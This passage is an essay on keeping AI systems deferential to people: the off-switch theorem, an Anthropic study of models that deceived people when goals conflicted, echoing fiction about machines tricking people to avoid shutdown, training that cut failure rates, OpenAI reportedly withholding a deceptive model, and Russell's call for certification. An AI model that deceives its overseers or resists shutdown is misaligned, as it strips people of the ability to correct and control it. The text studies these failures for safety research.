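A robot that tries to meet a negotiated standard for its role can be as unsure about what the standard requires as it would be about what Alice wants. The off-switch theorem would still apply if $U$ measured how well an action met the standard, provided that the standard allowed scores that could be averaged and that Alice pressed the switch exactly when the action fell short. The second condition is less plausible for a negotiated standard than for Alice's own preferences. She knows whether she would like the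 hotel, but she may not know whether booking it would be fair to the other people who had a say in the rules.

Role-based standards also leave open what happens if a capable machine fails to learn its role. In that case, people would again need a switch that doesn't depend on what the machine has learned.

### What developers rely on

Anthropic has trained its Claude models to give priority to human decisions. Infobae's *¿Se le puede enseñar a una IA a portarse bien?* (2026) describes a study that the company published in May 2026 on why its models sometimes deceived people when goals conflicted. The study attributed the behaviour to early training, when a model learns to imitate internet text, including fiction about machines that trick people to avoid shutdown. Most of the later safety training had used short conversations, so it hadn't prepared the models to handle emails and files on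 their own.

Anthropic first wrote 10,000 examples that resembled its tests and trained a model on only the correct responses. The failure rate fell from 22% to 15%. Anthropic then rewrote the responses so that the model explained why deception violated its principles and why a person should make the final decision. Training on these responses reduced the failure rate to 3%.

This approach treats a person's decision more as authority than as evidence of what the person wants. The model learns that a person should decide, and learns reasons for this, but the result doesn't depend on the model being unsure what that person wants. Nothing in the method would therefore make the model defer less as it learned more about its user. However, no theorem establishes when a model trained this way will defer, and there is only a failure rate on particular tests. Infobae also reports that training on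 near-copies of a test almost eliminated the known misbehaviour but left the model much more likely to fail on different problems.

Like Russell, the study attributes the problem to imitation, but its results are evidence against his view that later training can't help. The fall from 22% to 3% is a large improvement, though 3% is still far above the failure rates he asks for, and a model might behave worse in situations unlike the tests.

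If training doesn't produce a model that stays within its limits, a developer can withhold it from the public. The Information reported that OpenAI did this with the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Because this safeguard lies outside the model, it doesn't depend on the model deferring to customers. However, it works only if tests find the fault, and it offers no protection while the model is running inside the company.

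Russell welcomed OpenAI's decision, but he wants governments to make such checks compulsory. According to InternetUA, he proposed state certification before release, as for passenger aircraft, and criticised the call by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he is more favourable to the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that call. He compares only slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, but he reads the essay as asking for "a barrier across the track" that developers can pass only by demonstrating that their system has the necessary safety properties.

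Certification wouldn't require a developer to use assistance games. A company could seek certification for a machine that is unsure of human preferences, one trained to leave decisions to people, or one with a verified shutdown module. The regulator would need evidence that the machine still stops when its model of human values is wrong, and tests on machines whose models are right can't provide it.
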